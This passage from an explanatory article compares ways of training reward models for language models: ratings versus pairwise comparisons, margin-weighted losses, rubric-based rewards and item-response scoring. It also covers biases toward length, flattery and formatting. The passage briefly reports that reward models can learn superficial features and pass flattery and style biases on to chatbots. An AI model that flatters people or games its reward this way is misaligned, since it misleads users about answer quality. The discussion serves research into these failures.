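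RewardBench tests only whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers to the same question, so it doesn't measure the absolute level that may have helped ratings in the translation study. On the other hand, the annotators rated each answer with the other one in front of them, so the study compares two ways of recording a judgment and training on it. It doesn't test whether judging answers separately produces a different reward model from judging them together.

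Training on ratings first and scaled comparisons second raised the score to 93.7. Following ratings with ordinary comparisons gave 92.7, and following them with the margin version gave 93.0, no better than ratings alone, so the order of training alone doesn't explain the gain. Exaggerating the change made by the second stage of training raised the score further, to 94.1. The researchers tried 29 settings for how far to exaggerate it, so some of that 0.4-point increase may be luck.

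Strength can also come from the number of judges who agree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked a language model to compare the same two answers $n$ times. If it chose the first answer $k$ times, the margin was

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

The margin is 1 for a unanimous result and 0 for an even split. Adding it to the loss brought the reward model's predictions closer to people's overall preferences. But in the earlier example, where 60% of judges slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, the margin would be 0.2 in favour of A however strongly the minority felt.

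### Rewards from rubrics

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly tried a third source of rewards, in which a language model checks each answer against a rubric written for the question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight $w_j$ of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. In a second version, which did best overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

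The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which uses rubrics by doctors. They also varied whether the judge's instructions drew on a reference answer, either directly or through the rubric:

| | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating with a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

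Adding either a rubric or a reference answer alone raised the score by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat ratings with a reference answer, but the difference was 0.3 points. Models trained on rubrics also have an advantage on HealthBench, because it scores answers in a similar way. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is a fairer test. The relative improvement over plain ratings was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

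Gunjal and colleagues justify rubrics partly by pointing out that reward models trained on comparisons tend to learn superficial features such as length. They did not train such a model, so their results show that rubrics improve ratings but not that rubrics are better than comparisons.

Adding up points has its own problem. With the weights above, an answer that meets one essential criterion gets the same reward as an answer that misses it but meets one important and one optional criterion. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead estimate quality from the pattern of criteria met. The standard two-parameter model for this is

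$$P(c_j = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the quality of the answer, $b_j$ is the difficulty of the criterion and $a_j$ is how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad ones. A criterion that good and bad answers meet equally often has an $a_j$ near 0 and barely affects the estimate. Many of the legal criteria in *JudgmentBench* were like this. The method scored 1.7 points above GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Gunjal and colleagues used, averaged over four test sets.

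GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Gunjal and colleagues used groups of 16. Even a rubric score with a clear absolute meaning therefore becomes relative during training, and the above-average answers in a group are reinforced even if all 16 are poor.

Rubrics can also come from comparisons. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on image generation, a model writes criteria to explain why people preferred one image in a pair to the other. A second step checks that the criteria lead to the same choice. A judge then uses the collected criteria to compare new images, and the winner gets a fixed reward and the loser a fixed penalty. A developer can read and correct the criteria, which isn't possible with an ordinary reward model's single score.

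### Length, flattery and style

Lambert lists several biases in preference data besides length and flattery, including a preference for certain formatting and prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer influences the judgment too much. A reward model can pass these biases on to the chatbot. It is less clear whether using ratings would reduce this effect.

Bansal and colleagues found no clear preference for longer or shorter answers in either format. Chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and answers rated 7 were about as long as those rated 3. But Alpaca's answers were limited to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), so none could be very long.

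According to the same study's abstract, people rated dense answers higher but favoured accuracy when they compared answers. The study's main example contradicts this, because two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the denser one, while the people who rated it marked it down. There were too few people for either pattern to be convincing.

Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive or flattering tone sways language models' comparisons more easily than their ratings. This suggests that a reward model trained on such comparisons would favour that tone too, though they didn't train reward models on the results.

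In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the model trained on ratings did better on hard chat and safety than the model trained on unweighted comparisons, but worse on reasoning (mathematics and code). Weighting comparisons by the strength of the preference removed most of these differences, so they probably come more from the loss function than from what annotators noticed in each format.

The length of a trained chatbot's answers also depends on the training method, even when the preferences come from the same annotators. Wang and colleagues' starting model wrote an average of 1,729 characters per answer. Reinforcement learning with their best reward model raised this to 2,200, while training directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, lowered it to about 1,500.

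Rubric rewards can shorten answers as well. In *Autorubric* (2026), training a small model with instruction-following rubrics reduced its average answer from 1,097 tokens to 733 and raised the number of answers that met every criterion from 21 to 30 out of 81. The experiment had no comparable model trained on ratings or comparisons, so the shorter answers may come from the particular instructions and criteria rather than the rubric format.

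None of these experiments directly measured what the two kinds of reward model favour. A researcher could do so by training one model on ratings and another on comparisons of the same answers, then checking whether each model's scores change when padding, flattery or extra formatting is added to new answers.
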